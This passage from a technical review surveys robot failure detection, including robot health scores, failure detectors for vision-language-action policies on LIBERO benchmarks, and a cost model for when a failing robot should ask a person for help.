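To calculate robot health, they add the five probabilities, scale the total to get an overall *P*, and sum *P* × log *P* over a period of time. As printed, this formula has a serious flaw, because it can give a robot in the worst condition the same score as a perfectly healthy one. If *P* is the average of the five values, each moment contributes 0 when none of the vitals indicates trouble, −0.37 when two are at their maximum, −0.18 when four are, and 0 again when all five are. A later paper by the group, *Model Predictive Degree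 of Automation Regulation for Mobile Robots* (Braun, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023), sums 1 − *P* instead, which falls steadily as the robot's condition worsens.

Health fell under difficult conditions in the 2022 experiments. A simulated Husky drove over increasingly uneven ground with increasing laser noise, 15 times in each condition. A real one made 14 runs at each of three levels of difficulty and failed to finish five of the 42. Runs with lower average health took longer, and the correlation between average health and run time was −0.93 in simulation and −0.77 on the real robot.

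Ramesh and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that health measures performance during a run as effectively as completion time does afterwards. Two of the vitals measure whether the robot has stopped or is moving away from its goal, and either will make the run take longer. The correlation with completion time also uses the average over the whole run, so it does not show that low health early on predicts a failure later.

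### Using health to decide who drives

The simplest way to use a measure of a robot's health is to show it to the operator. In *Robot Health Indicator*, Ramesh, Englund and colleagues (2023) added a video-game-style health bar to the controls of a simulated Husky and tested it with eight people, who also had to compare rotated shapes on a second screen. Participants drove the robot by hand for 65% of the time it was unhealthy when they had the bar, compared with 45% without it. The robot was unhealthy for 62% of the run with the bar and 78% without it, but with so few people this difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.17). Accuracy on the shapes was 90% with the bar, down from 95% without it, perhaps because the bar was one more thing to watch.

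Braun and colleagues use software to decide whether the operator or the robot should drive. Every quarter of a second, it predicts the robot's health over the next five seconds under each driver and chooses the better option. A second version blends the two sets of commands. Comparing both drivers fixes a weakness in Roehr and Shi's rule, which can take control from the robot even when a person would do no better. In one part of the simulated course, the operator was distracted and limited to 20% of normal speed, while laser noise limited the robot to 60%, so the software left the robot in control. However, the operator was a computer model, and the software had advance information about how each area would affect both drivers.

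In *Experimental Evaluation of Model Predictive Mixed-Initiative Variable Autonomy Systems* (2023), Ramesh, Braun and colleagues tested a related system with people and a simulated robot. They had usable data from 14 participants, who could override the software at any time. Each participant also used an older system that switches control when the robot performs worse than an expert would.

With the health-based system, participants overrode the software 2.2 times per run on average, down from 6.4. Neither the completion time nor the robot's average health changed significantly. Participants drove by hand for 45% of the run instead of 36%, and took longer to answer questions in a second task. The researchers had programmed in which hazards each part of the course contained and stored the expected health for each in a table, information that a robot in an unfamiliar building would lack. The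 experiment therefore shows that people object less to well-timed switches, but not that the robot can time them well in an unknown place.

Ramesh (2025), in *Robot triage and variable autonomy for Human-Robot teaming*, extended the framework to several robots that may need help at once. An operator could use each robot's health to help decide which to attend to first, though the most damaged robot may not be the most important to the mission.

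### Risk to the task, and faults nobody listed

Robot health shows that something is wrong, but not whether the task is at risk. If a robot has been stuck for five seconds and has a minute of driving left, its health is the same whether its deadline is in two minutes or an hour. Assumption-alignment tracking includes the deadline, so the probability of success it estimates would differ.

The second-level score is easy to misread because a robot that correctly predicts its own failure should get a high score. If a designer used only this score to trigger help requests, the robot would not ask for help in the cases where it is most certain to fail. The score has to be used with the first-level prediction or converted into a revised chance of success.

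All three methods depend on a list, much as MQA depends on its list of monitored quantities. Ramesh and colleagues state that their framework works only if at least one vital captures the effect of a problem. Their first version (Ramesh, Chiou and Stolkin, 2021) used largely different vitals, including radio signal strength and how quickly the robot covered new ground. A fading radio link would have lowered the robot's health in that version, but in the 2022 version it would do so only once it disturbed the robot's movement or sensors.

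In assumption-alignment tracking, progress checkers partly compensate for gaps in the list of assumptions, because they can catch an unlisted fault once it slows the robot down. They cannot catch a fault that leaves progress unchanged, such as the lost cargo that ET-GOA can also miss. Unless somebody has written a check for that fault, the first level will predict success, the second level will probably confirm that prediction, and the vitals will look normal. Failure detectors trained on data do not need a hand-written list, but they depend on what the data contain.

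### A file that records what the robot does not know

Language models could take over some of the work of documenting a robot. *iAm.md* (Guarino, Musumeci and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses a robot's technical files and running software to write a plain-text description of its body, sensors, movements and software functions. Before writing code for a task, a language-model agent reads this description and checks whether the robot and its surroundings support the user's request.

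The file also has to list what remains unknown. For the simulated one-armed robot in the study, a "successful" gripper movement meant only that the fingers had reached the right position. No sensor could confirm that they were holding anything, so the file listed this as unknown. A designer could turn such an entry into a new checker or a reason to ask a person. Listing unknowns helps with forgotten assumptions, but only those that fit the file's categories.

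In the experiment, two agents each had to write a program that made the robot pick up a drink can and put it on a sofa, but only one had the file. The agent with the file succeeded after 50.4 minutes, and 4 of its 10 attempts to grasp the can worked. The other failed in all 19 of its attempts and ran out of time after 110 minutes. The first agent then adapted its program to move a cube across a table, which took 94.5 minutes.

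The experiment ran each condition once, on one simulated robot, so the difference could be partly luck. It measured whether the agents could write a working program, and both tasks were possible. To test self-assessment, researchers would have to include impossible tasks and count how often the agent recognised them.

The system writes the file once for each robot setup, so later wear or damage can make it outdated. The agent can compare the file with the robot's live software, but nothing forces the agent to act on what it reads. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) similarly calls robot skill files "advice" that a model may weigh, whereas safety checks apply whenever the model calls a tool. Guarino and colleagues plan to add an independent check that approves each movement before a physical robot carries it out.

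## How reliably failure detectors work on learned robot policies

Many newer robot arms run on vision-language-action models. These large networks are trained on recorded demonstrations and turn camera images and a written instruction directly into the next movement. They usually don't predict what the camera should show afterwards, so MQA has no forecast to compare with what the robot observes. Nobody wrote down the networks' assumptions either, so engineers can't build a checker for each one. Lyu, Chen and Beksi (2026) add in *SentryVLA* that these networks typically output movements without any usable sign of how reliable they are.

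Some of the detectors described earlier use a separately trained world model. A failure detector can instead check the policy network, the movements it proposes or the video for signs of trouble.

### Where the warning signs come from

**The network's internal features.** Before it outputs a movement, the network condenses the images and the instruction into a long list of numbers, its hidden features. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) uses them to predict failure. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, describe the procedure:

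1. Run the robot policy many times and label each run as a success or a failure.
2. Record the hidden features at every time step.
3. Train a small second network to turn the features into a risk score for the whole run.
4. Set a time-varying threshold by conformal calibration on successful runs.

SAFE needs failed runs for training. One part of Lyu and colleagues' system trains only on successful runs. It fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of those runs and scores each new moment by its Mahalanobis distance from that distribution. However, they used both successful and failed runs to choose the alarm threshold.

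**Disagreement among sampled actions.** Some networks, including the widely used π0, start from random noise, so the same image can lead to different movements. A detector can sample 32 movements, for example, and check whether they all reach for the cup or half reach for the bowl instead. FIPER, a detector by Römer and colleagues, combines this disagreement with a measure of how unfamiliar the camera image is, and raises an alarm only when both are high. Sampling is slow. *ReAP* reports that FIPER took 225 milliseconds per check, compared with 67 for the policy alone.

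**Lack of progress in the video.** RoboMeter, a model trained on many robot recordings, estimates from video how much of a task is complete. *ReAP* turns it into a detector that raises an alarm when estimated progress falls below the range of successful runs. This detector can catch a robot that moves smoothly but achieves nothing. It was almost as accurate as *ReAP*'s own camera-based detector, but RoboMeter gave some failed runs high progress scores.

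**Token-level uncertainty.** Some networks write each movement as a series of tokens, assigning probabilities to the options in a fixed vocabulary much as a chatbot does with words. One option at 97% suggests confidence, while four options at 25% each suggest doubt, with an entropy of 2 bits. *Ask Before You Act* (Karli, Kurumisawa and Fitzgerald, 2025) and *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) use this uncertainty to trigger requests for human help.

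How well such scores predict failure seems to depend heavily on the network. Lyu and colleagues tested four simple token scores, but not the two help-request systems. AUC was between 0.77 and 0.83 for a simulated robot running OpenVLA-OFT, but only 26 of its 600 runs failed. For π0, AUC was between 0.49 and 0.66 in simulation and between 0.66 and 0.71 on a real arm. Both networks output continuous movements, so these results only indirectly test how well token uncertainty could predict failure in a network that chooses its movements as tokens.

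**Predicted risk of the next action.** *ReAP* uses a detector and a predictor, either of which can raise the alarm. The detector scores the current camera images using a general-purpose image network that is separate from the policy. The predictor takes the movements that the policy proposes, estimates what the detector's features will be after them, and scores those features in the same way.

The proposed movement affects the prediction. When the developers substituted movements from another run of the same task, the predictor's balanced accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.67. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures a detector catches and the share of successes it does not flag, so guessing scores 0.5.

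### Detection, false alarms and timing on the same runs

Most detector studies use their own runs and measures, so their headline figures are hard to compare. *ReAP* compares several detectors on the same runs of LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated tabletop tasks. Two policies, OpenVLA and π0, each made 150 test runs. OpenVLA failed in 75 of them and π0 in 60.

The table gives averages over five nominal error levels from 5% to 25%. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published balanced accuracy and the number of failures caught. Timing is measured from the start of the failure, as a share of the run's length, and covers only the failures each detector caught.

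| Detector | OpenVLA: caught | OpenVLA: false alarms | OpenVLA: timing | π0: caught | π0: false alarms | π0: timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE, simpler version | 49% | 12% | 5% late | 84% | 11% | 2% late |
| FIPER | 68% | 7% | 49% late | 85% | 12% | 18% late |
| STAC, action disagreement only | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable | 94% | 78% | 8% early |
| *ReAP*, both parts | 81% | 27% | 8% early | 78% | 5% | 5% early |

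STAC, an older method that checks whether sampled movements are consistent over time, caught nearly every failure early but also flagged 78% of the successful runs. FIPER made few false alarms with OpenVLA, but its alarms came half a run too late. OpenVLA normally gives only one answer per image, so the researchers had to generate artificial samples for FIPER, which may have put the method at a disadvantage.

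The comparison with SAFE depends on how SAFE's training data is labeled. SAFE originally labels every moment of a failed run as a failure. *ReAP* retrained it with labels that rise steadily from 0 at the start of a failed run to 1 at the end. With OpenVLA, this lowered SAFE's balanced accuracy from 0.80 to 0.69 but moved its average alarm from 93% of the way through the run to 64%, counting a missed failure as 100%. The original SAFE was slightly more accurate than ReAP, which scored 0.77, but its alarms were of little use to anyone hoping to step in.

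On a real two-armed robot running π0.5, a later version of π0, the same researchers tested three tasks with 40 runs each:

| Real task | *ReAP* | SAFE | FIPER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Folding cloth | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Stacking plates | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Picking up cubes | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

These figures are balanced accuracies. Only about ten of the plate-stacking runs failed, so catching one more failure would raise the score by 0.05. Only the cube task has a clear gap between ReAP and SAFE, and FIPER did as well as ReAP there.

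Lyu and colleagues report a much lower false-alarm rate for their feature-distance monitor. In 600 simulated runs of π0 on LIBERO-Object, a different set of tasks, it flagged 156 of 259 failures (60%) and only 3 of 341 successes (under 1%). It also flagged all 65 runs in which the robot reached an unsafe state. In 240 runs across six tasks on a real UR5 arm, its AUC was 0.91, compared with 0.75 for the best of the simpler scores, which measured how jerky the planned movements were.

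Robot-WATCHDOG, by Rolland and colleagues, tracks objects in the video and compares their paths and relative motion with those in successful demonstrations, without looking inside the policy. It can therefore detect a cup in the wrong place even if the arm's movement looks normal. The researchers tested it on recordings of real robots doing six tasks, such as setting a table and sorting waste on a conveyor belt.

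On four tasks from an existing benchmark, the better of its two versions flagged 80% of failure moments and 12% of normal moments. On two new tasks, it flagged 75% and 9%. These rates are per moment, so they can't be compared with the per-run rates above. At 15 frames a second, flagging 9% of normal moments would mean more than one false alarm a second, unless the designer combined neighbouring alarms.

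The strongest baseline was AP-Fréchet, a simple geometric comparison of object paths. It flagged 54% of failure moments on the benchmark tasks and 70% on the new ones, with about as many false alarms as Robot-WATCHDOG. On the conveyor belt, it did better overall than Robot-WATCHDOG. The main text of the paper compares Robot-WATCHDOG with weaker baselines, which makes its advantage look larger than it is. People controlled the robots in the benchmark recordings, and a learned policy may fail in other ways.

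### New tasks, objects, lighting and cameras

A detector has to work on tasks and in rooms that its training did not cover. Lyu and colleagues tested this for π0 on four groups of simulated tasks, holding back three tasks in each group from training. The table shows the AUC on familiar and new tasks.

| Task group | SAFE, familiar | SAFE, new | Feature distance, familiar | Feature distance, new |
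| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIBERO-Object | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| LIBERO-10 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The kind of task affected detector performance far more than whether the detector had been trained on that task. On LIBERO-Spatial, where the robot has to pick out a bowl by its position, every detector performed close to chance, even on tasks it had been trained on. Testing only on LIBERO-Object would not have revealed this weakness.

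SAFE also looks worse here on LIBERO-10 than in the earlier comparison, possibly because Lyu and colleagues truncated the runs of each task. Failed runs often continue until the time limit, so a detector can do well partly by detecting that a run has lasted too long. Truncation should make run length less informative.

*ReAP* also lost accuracy on new tasks. With OpenVLA, its balanced accuracy was 0.77 on familiar tasks and 0.68 on three new ones, where SAFE scored 0.65. The researchers made this test easier by setting the thresholds using successful runs of the new tasks. A detector trained on one policy and used on another lost less accuracy on π0 (0.82 instead of 0.87) than on OpenVLA (0.68 instead of 0.77).

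SAFECAST tries to prepare a detector for changed conditions. Rajaprakash and colleagues altered the scene or the instruction, for example by adding a stray object or rewording the command, ran the policy again, and added these runs to SAFE's training and calibration data. They tested the resulting detector on a real Franka arm with new objects, new tasks, clutter, different lighting and different starting positions, and in simulation on an altered version of LIBERO.

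The main measure was F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The table compares the F1 scores with that of a trivial detector that raises an alarm on every run.

| Setting | Alarm on every run | SAFE | SAFECAST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
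| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in all four settings. But on the real arm with π0, both had much lower F1 scores than the detector that always raises an alarm. F1 does not count successful runs that are correctly left alone, so constant alarms score well when most runs fail, as about 58% did here. Even so, SAFE's F1 of 0.17 at a nominal error level of 10% means it caught only roughly one failure in ten, while SAFECAST caught about one in five.

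The researchers also report a ROC-AUC, but they calculate it only over the part of the curve that their thresholds cover. The trivial detector scores 0 on this measure instead of the usual 0.5, so SAFE's 0.26 on the real arm does not mean it did worse than guessing.

Mixing all the alterations the researchers tried generally worked less well than using only stray objects and reworded instructions. A designer therefore has to guess which changes the robot will meet and can't safely rely on adding more variety instead.

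There is less evidence about how lighting and camera position affect failure detectors. The real-arm results for SAFECAST combine lighting with several other changes, so they don't show the effect of lighting alone. Lyu and colleagues changed the lighting and moved the camera in 720 real runs that also included cluttered scenes. Their method for choosing among sampled movements raised the average success rate from about 45% to 67%, but they did not measure whether alarms remained accurate.

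### Do the promised error rates hold?

Changed conditions can break the assumption behind conformal calibration. Rajaprakash and colleagues state that their altered runs bring the calibration data closer to the new conditions in practice but do not restore the guarantee. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robot manipulation, distinguishes between formal guarantees, statistical support, and rules that have only worked in tests. By that standard, a conformal threshold loses its statistical support when the robot enters a different kitchen and becomes a rule that has only worked in tests. The survey also describes intervention triggered by uncertainty as immature.

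False-alarm rates can miss their target even in familiar conditions. The five nominal levels in the LIBERO-10 comparison average 15%, but the actual rates in the table above ranged from 5% to 78%. One reason is that the researchers chose the type of threshold separately for most detectors, and some types do not control errors over the whole run. Another is that *ReAP* has two parts with separate thresholds, and either can raise the alarm, so its combined rate can approach twice the nominal level. *ReAP*'s rate reached 27% with OpenVLA.

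Robot-WATCHDOG's nominal level is an even worse estimate of its false-alarm rate at individual moments. Rolland and colleagues found that it flagged between 0.2% and 3% of normal moments at a level of 5%, and only 10% to 15% at a level of 99%. Their calibration aims to control errors per run, so the level need not match the rate per moment, but a supervisor who read "99%" as the chance of a false alarm at any moment would greatly overestimate it.

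### Is there time to act?

With OpenVLA, *ReAP* raised its alarms an average of 8% of a run before the failure began. Failed runs lasted 535 steps, so the lead was about 43 steps, or roughly two seconds at 20 steps a second. This is long enough for a robot to stop itself, but a supervisor busy with something else would need longer just to look at the screen.

The average probably overstates how much useful warning the detector gives. The detector raised alarms in 27% of successful runs, so some early alarms in failed runs may have been false alarms that happened to come before a real problem. The moment of failure is also uncertain, because an AI model estimated it from sampled video frames.

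A further problem is that ReAP's best type of threshold depends on the fraction of the run that has passed, which a live system would have to estimate because a robot can't know it until the run ends. When the researchers used elapsed time instead, the balanced accuracy of the camera-based detector with OpenVLA fell from 0.74 to 0.65. Its average alarm came 69% of the way through the run instead of 45%, again counting missed failures as 100%.

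Predicting further ahead did not produce earlier alarms. With π0, the predictor's average alarm came 46% of the way through the run whether it predicted one step ahead or ten, and slightly later when it predicted thirty steps ahead. The rising training labels affected alarm timing much more. Without them, the camera-based detector's average alarm with OpenVLA came 95% of the way through the run.

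A robot that can pause safely needs much less warning. Lyu and colleagues placed an object beyond the reach of a real arm, so that the policy would push the arm towards its limits. Without the monitor, the arm's built-in protection had to stop it in all 20 trials. With the monitor, the robot paused before the protection was triggered in 16 of 20 trials, and could then wait for a person. All these trials were bound to fail, so they don't measure how often the monitor would interrupt a robot that was working properly. Pausing is also a poor response when a robot is halfway through a task such as pouring hot water.

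### Does a monitor share the policy's blind spots?

SAFE and similar detectors rely on features that the policy itself computes. This raises the worry that such a monitor will miss the very mistakes that the policy cannot see. The argument has three premises:

1. The policy chooses its movements from its internal features.
2. Some failures happen because those features leave out or distort something important. For example, they may be the same whether the requested cup is on the left or the right.
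3. A monitor that reads only those features must give the same score to two situations in which they are identical.

The monitor therefore cannot warn of such a failure until its consequences change the features, for instance when the wrong cup appears in the gripper, and by then the warning may be too late.

The first premise describes how these networks work, and the third is a matter of logic. The dispute is about the second, particularly how many failures it covers. A network can also fail when its features contain the right information but it outputs a poor movement, or when the object slips. A monitor can learn to recognise those cases.

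Several results suggest that the blind spots are real. On LIBERO-Spatial, where success depends on telling positions apart, detectors that use the policy's features performed close to chance. Disagreement among samples did no better, with an AUC of 0.51, as expected if the policy were consistently wrong. Rajaprakash and colleagues also found that π0 often ignored the word "not". When they told it not to do its usual task, its success rate fell from over 90% to around 50%, and adding such runs to the training data did not improve failure detection. Each result has other possible explanations. For example, LIBERO-Spatial failures may be hard for any method to recognise.

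However, the policy's features clearly contain a lot of information about failure. With π0 on LIBERO-10, SAFE had a balanced accuracy of 0.87, while the separate camera-based detector in *ReAP* reached 0.84. That detector beat SAFE by 0.06 to 0.19 with the three other simulated policies. But SAFE used the rising labels in these tests, and with its original labels it would have beaten the detector on OpenVLA as well. The gains from a separate image network are therefore hard to distinguish from the effects of training.

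A monitor that doesn't rely on the policy also needs information that reveals failures. When Lyu and colleagues monitored only the arm's position readings on LIBERO-10, the AUC on new tasks was 0.49, compared with 0.64 for the policy's features. Rolland and colleagues replaced the object positions in the learned version of their monitor with features from a general image network, and it then flagged every normal moment of their table-setting task. With object positions, it left 92% of normal moments unflagged and caught 84% of failure moments. That monitor is independent of the policy, but it tracks only the centre of each object, so it can't tell an upright cup from one lying on its side in the same place.

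Two monitors can also miss the same failures. In one test with OpenVLA, the detector in *ReAP* missed 30 of 75 failures and the predictor missed 17. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 7 failures, but they both missed 13. With π0, the expected number was about 4 and the actual number was 9. Some failures may be hard for any monitor to catch, but the detector and predictor also score the same kind of image features, which makes shared misses more likely.

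To measure the policy's blind spots directly, researchers would have to run an internal monitor and an independent one on the same failures. They would then check whether the failures that only the internal monitor missed began with an error in how the policy interpreted the scene. A touch sensor in the gripper would be a particularly good independent monitor, because it could detect a lost object that no camera can see.

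Even a well-chosen second monitor adds false alarms if an alarm from either monitor can trigger a request for help. In the same OpenVLA test, responding to an alarm from either monitor caught 62 of 75 failures and interrupted 21 of 75 successful runs. Requiring alarms from both reduced the interruptions to 6 but caught only 41 failures.

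## When asking a person is worth the cost

An alarm from a failure detector is a reason for doubt, but on its own it is a poor reason to interrupt someone, because it doesn't show whether a person could help. Asking is worthwhile only if the answer is likely to improve the robot's next action enough to justify the interruption.

Suppose a rescue robot cannot tell whether the flat object ahead is a fallen door or a tabletop. If it would drive around either one, the answer won't change what it does. If the air is so dusty that the supervisor sees no more than the robot does, the answer will be a guess. And if a wrong choice would mean reversing for only ten seconds, the robot may as well try.

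In *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction*, Lidard, Pham and colleagues (2024) had a robot ask for help only when the answer could change its action. In their main example, the robot must infer how a person wants objects sorted into three bins. A carrot might belong with the vegetables or with the orange things. The robot lists the plausible intentions, works out the action for each, and asks if the actions differ. It may be unsure whether a bin is for "vegetables" or "produce", but the carrot goes into the same bin either way, so it doesn't ask. The method needed 5–30% less help than the alternatives they tested.

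### The act-or-ask threshold

Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, calculate when a question pays for a robot that has just failed at a task. The robot has a diagnosis, and each possible cause has one prepared repair, such as squeezing harder if the grip was weak. It can carry out the repair that matches its diagnosis, or first ask a person one question. Costs are in units of one retry:

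- A correct repair costs 1.
- A wrong repair costs 10 more, because the robot has to carry it out, undo it and start again.
- A question costs 3.
- The person names the right cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful answer 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time.

Let *p* be the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is right. The average cost of acting on it is

act = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 11 = 11 − 10*p*

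If the robot asks, it pays 3 and follows any definite answer. After an unhelpful answer it falls back on its own diagnosis:

ask = 3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10*p*) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5*p*

The two costs are equal when *p* = 5/8.5, or about 0.59. Below that, asking is better.

| Chance that the diagnosis is right | Cost of acting | Cost of asking | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 7.0 | 5.4 | ask |
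| 59% | 5.1 | 5.1 | equal |
| 80% | 3.0 | 4.8 | act |

Asking a question uses 3 units and raises the chance of a correct repair from *p* to 0.80 + 0.15*p*. For a robot that is right 40% of the time, the chance rises by 46 percentage points, which saves 4.6 units. For one that is right 80% of the time, the chance rises by 12 points, which saves 1.2 units, less than the question uses.

The general formula simplifies to

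*p*\* = (*c* − *a*/*w*) / (*c* + *e*)

where *c* is the chance that the person is right, *e* the chance that the person is wrong, *a* the price of a question and *w* the extra cost of a wrong repair. The threshold moves a long way with the price:

| Price of a question | Ask if the chance of a correct diagnosis is below |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 94% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 6 | 24% |
| 10 | never ask |

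Whether a question is worth asking depends on the person's knowledge as well as the penalty for asking. A robot that is right more than 94% of the time would do worse by following this person's answers, even if asking carried no penalty. With a penalty of 3, asking is worthwhile only if the person names the right cause more than 30% of the time, however poor the robot's own diagnosis is.

An alarm justifies a help request when the request saves more on average than it uses up. The detector described earlier caught 90% of failures and flagged 10% of good runs, so when 5% of runs failed, only 32% of its alarms were real. Suppose a failure means a loss of 10 units, a request means a loss of 3, and the supervisor prevents 80% of the real failures they are asked about. Asking after every alarm then saves an average of 0.32 × 0.80 × 10, or about 2.6 units per request, which is less than the 3 units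 lost by asking. If a second check, such as a fresh simulation of the task, raised the share of real alarms to half, each request would save an average of 4 units, which is more than the 3 lost.

Pathak and Krishna trace the threshold to Ronald Howard's 1966 work on the value of information. They measure how often robots' diagnoses are right, which the formula requires and which earlier benchmarks of robot failure had not provided. This input must be a real probability, so a GOA calculated from seconds to spare cannot be used for it.

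### What a camera and a force sensor reveal

After a real failure, nobody may know the true cause for certain. Pathak and Krishna therefore caused the failures themselves, in a simulator where an arm picks up an object and carries it to a goal. They produced 2,200 failures of each of three kinds:

- In grasp failures, the object slips out during the lift because the grip is weak, the object is heavy or its surface is slippery.
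- In detection failures, the robot cannot find the object because something hides it, it is absent, the light is dim or the instruction uses a name the robot does not know.
- In placement failures, the container is closed, nearly full or out of reach.

They then trained small classifiers to identify the cause from either camera images or force data (wrist forces and gripper state). A classifier can score well for the wrong reasons, so they applied three checks. When they scrambled the cause labels and retrained the classifier, its accuracy had to fall to chance. When they changed the camera angle or the look of the scene, it had to keep at least three quarters of its advantage over chance. The training and test episodes had to come from different simulation runs, so that near-copies could not appear in both.

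| Kind of failure | Evidence | Accuracy | Accuracy from new camera angles | Always guessing the most common cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grasp | force data | 0.99 | not applicable | 0.35 |
| Grasp | images, best classifier | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Detection | images | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| Placement | images | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.40 |

The near-perfect score for placement failures was misleading. One cause of these failures moved the container, so the classifier had learned where containers sit in the picture, and it lost most of its advantage over guessing when the camera moved. Pathak and Krishna excluded placement failures from their conclusions. The force-data classifier passed every check that applied to it, and it also scored 0.95 or better when trained on mild faults and tested on severe ones, or the reverse.

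A high score that survives the checks proves that the sensor data contain the answer, but a low score doesn't prove that the answer is missing, since a better classifier might find it. Pathak and Krishna tried five increasingly capable classifiers on the grasp images, and accuracy levelled off near 0.55. They also acknowledge that part of the contrast came from the simulator, which does not draw grip force, weight or friction. A real camera might show an arm sagging under a heavy object.

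### Six models that ignored the price

The same study tested whether six open vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, could diagnose these failures and decide when to ask. Each model saw eight frames of a failed attempt and chose either a cause from a list or "cannot be determined". Each kind of failure had 35 or 36 test episodes.

At first, three models almost always refused to give a diagnosis, and three almost always named a cause. Pathak and Krishna then moved the refusal option from the end of the list to the beginning for the models that refused, and tried three wordings of it.

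| Model | Grasp failures refused, option last → first | Detection failures refused, option last → first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 100% → 3–6% | 78% → 0% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 100% → 100% | 89–97% → 3–25% |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 100% → 97–100% | 97–100% → 61–92% |

In three of the six cases, most of the apparent caution came from the position of the refusal option. When that option came first, Qwen chose the second option on 33 of 35 grasp failures. Both Cosmos models still refused on grasp failures, where the images reveal little. With the refusal option first, Cosmos-Reason2 refused every grasp failure and answered most detection failures, which is roughly appropriate given the evidence. This seems to conflict with Pathak and Krishna's statement that no model distinguished the two kinds of failure under any prompt. But the pattern disappeared when the option moved back, and it did not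 improve the model's diagnoses.

The models' diagnoses were poor throughout. None beat the 0.40 scored by always naming the most common cause of grasp failure in the test set. On detection failures, the best scores were 0.42 from Pixtral and 0.39 from Cosmos3-Nano, both after the researchers removed the refusal option, while a small classifier reached 0.91. Pathak and Krishna summarise the image results as never better than guessing the most common cause, but those two scores do exceed the 0.31 that such guessing would score, by only three or four episodes.

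The models' confidence was almost useless for deciding when to ask a person. Qwen's stated confidence was 50 out of 100 for every grasp failure, and Cosmos-Reason2's was 100 even when its answer was that the cause could not be determined. Only the probability that Pixtral assigned internally to its chosen answer was informative. Asking only when that probability was low would have given 56% of the benefit of knowing exactly which diagnoses were wrong.

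One question to a person helped far more. A scripted stand-in answered with the reliabilities in the formula, and the four models for which the study reports results then chose the right repair 70–81% of the time. With accuracy near 0.32 on grasp failures, a model should ask at any price below about 5.3 and act on its own diagnosis above that. None did. As the stated price rose from 1 to 10:

- Qwen, Pixtral and Cosmos3-Nano asked about every grasp failure at every price.
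- InternVL3 went from asking about 97% to 77%, but it asked about almost no detection failures, which it diagnosed no better.
- Llama 3.2 asked 19–29% of the time throughout.
- Cosmos-Reason2 asked between 11% and 89% of the time, depending on the wording of the instructions and not on the price.

When each question carried a penalty of 10, Qwen ended up 4.6 to 6.3 units worse off per failure by asking than by acting on its own bad diagnosis. When the penalty was only 1, Llama lost about 5 units per failure by asking too rarely. Qwen and Cosmos-Reason2 mostly asked the person to confirm a cause they already favoured, sometimes just after answering that the cause could not be determined. Neither model ever asked what had gone wrong.

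The models probably did better with the scripted person than they would with a real one, because the scripted answers used the same words as the options. When the script only implied the cause, for example by saying that the object had barely moved when the robot lifted it, accuracy after asking fell from 0.79 to 0.54 for Qwen and from 0.77 to 0.48 for Cosmos3-Nano. Cosmos3-Nano's accuracy without asking was 0.31 to 0.39, so an indirect answer improved it by at most 0.17. That improvement is worth 1.7 units, which is less than the 3 units a question costs.

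These results come from a simulator, small test sets and models with 7 to 16 billion parameters. Pathak and Krishna tested no frontier models. They also chose the penalties themselves and used the same one for every wrong repair, which is crude because squeezing an egg too hard does more harm than squeezing a heavy box too hard. The practical advice depends less on the particular models. A designer can stage failures before deployment, count how often the robot diagnoses them correctly, and use that count to set the rule for when it asks for help. Like the robot's estimate of its own success, the count becomes outdated when the robot or its surroundings change.

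### Reading a sensor before asking

A robot may have a third option, which is to consult another of its own sensors. Pathak and Krishna priced this at 0.5 and gave the models the force data as ten lines of text. If the robot's diagnosis is then right with probability *s*, the average cost is

sense = 0.5 + 11 − 10*s*

Sensing therefore beats acting straight away if it raises accuracy by more than 5 percentage points. Qwen was right about 32% of the time on grasp failures from images alone and 51% of the time with the force data added, which gives these costs:

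| Price of a question | Act | Ask | Sense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.8 | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| 6 | 7.8 | 8.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 12.5 | 6.4 |

Sensing becomes the best choice once a question costs more than about 3.8. At a cost of 6 or more, it was the best choice for four of the six models. Cosmos-Reason2 could not use the text at all. Llama gained nothing from the text and images together, but its accuracy was 0.54 from the text alone, so a designer could help it by withholding the images. All these gains are small in absolute terms. From the text alone, four models beat the most common guess by two to five episodes out of 35.

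For grasp failures, the robot had a better option than asking a person. The small classifier that Pathak and Krishna trained on the force data was right 99% of the time, so a robot using it would lose about 1.6 units per failure. Qwen would lose 2.5 units by asking their scripted person, even if the question itself added nothing to the loss. The classifier needs labelled failures to learn from, and it would mislead a robot whose object slipped for a reason other than the three it was trained on. Still, anyone who plans to have a robot ask about a common fault should first check whether the robot's own data already show the cause.

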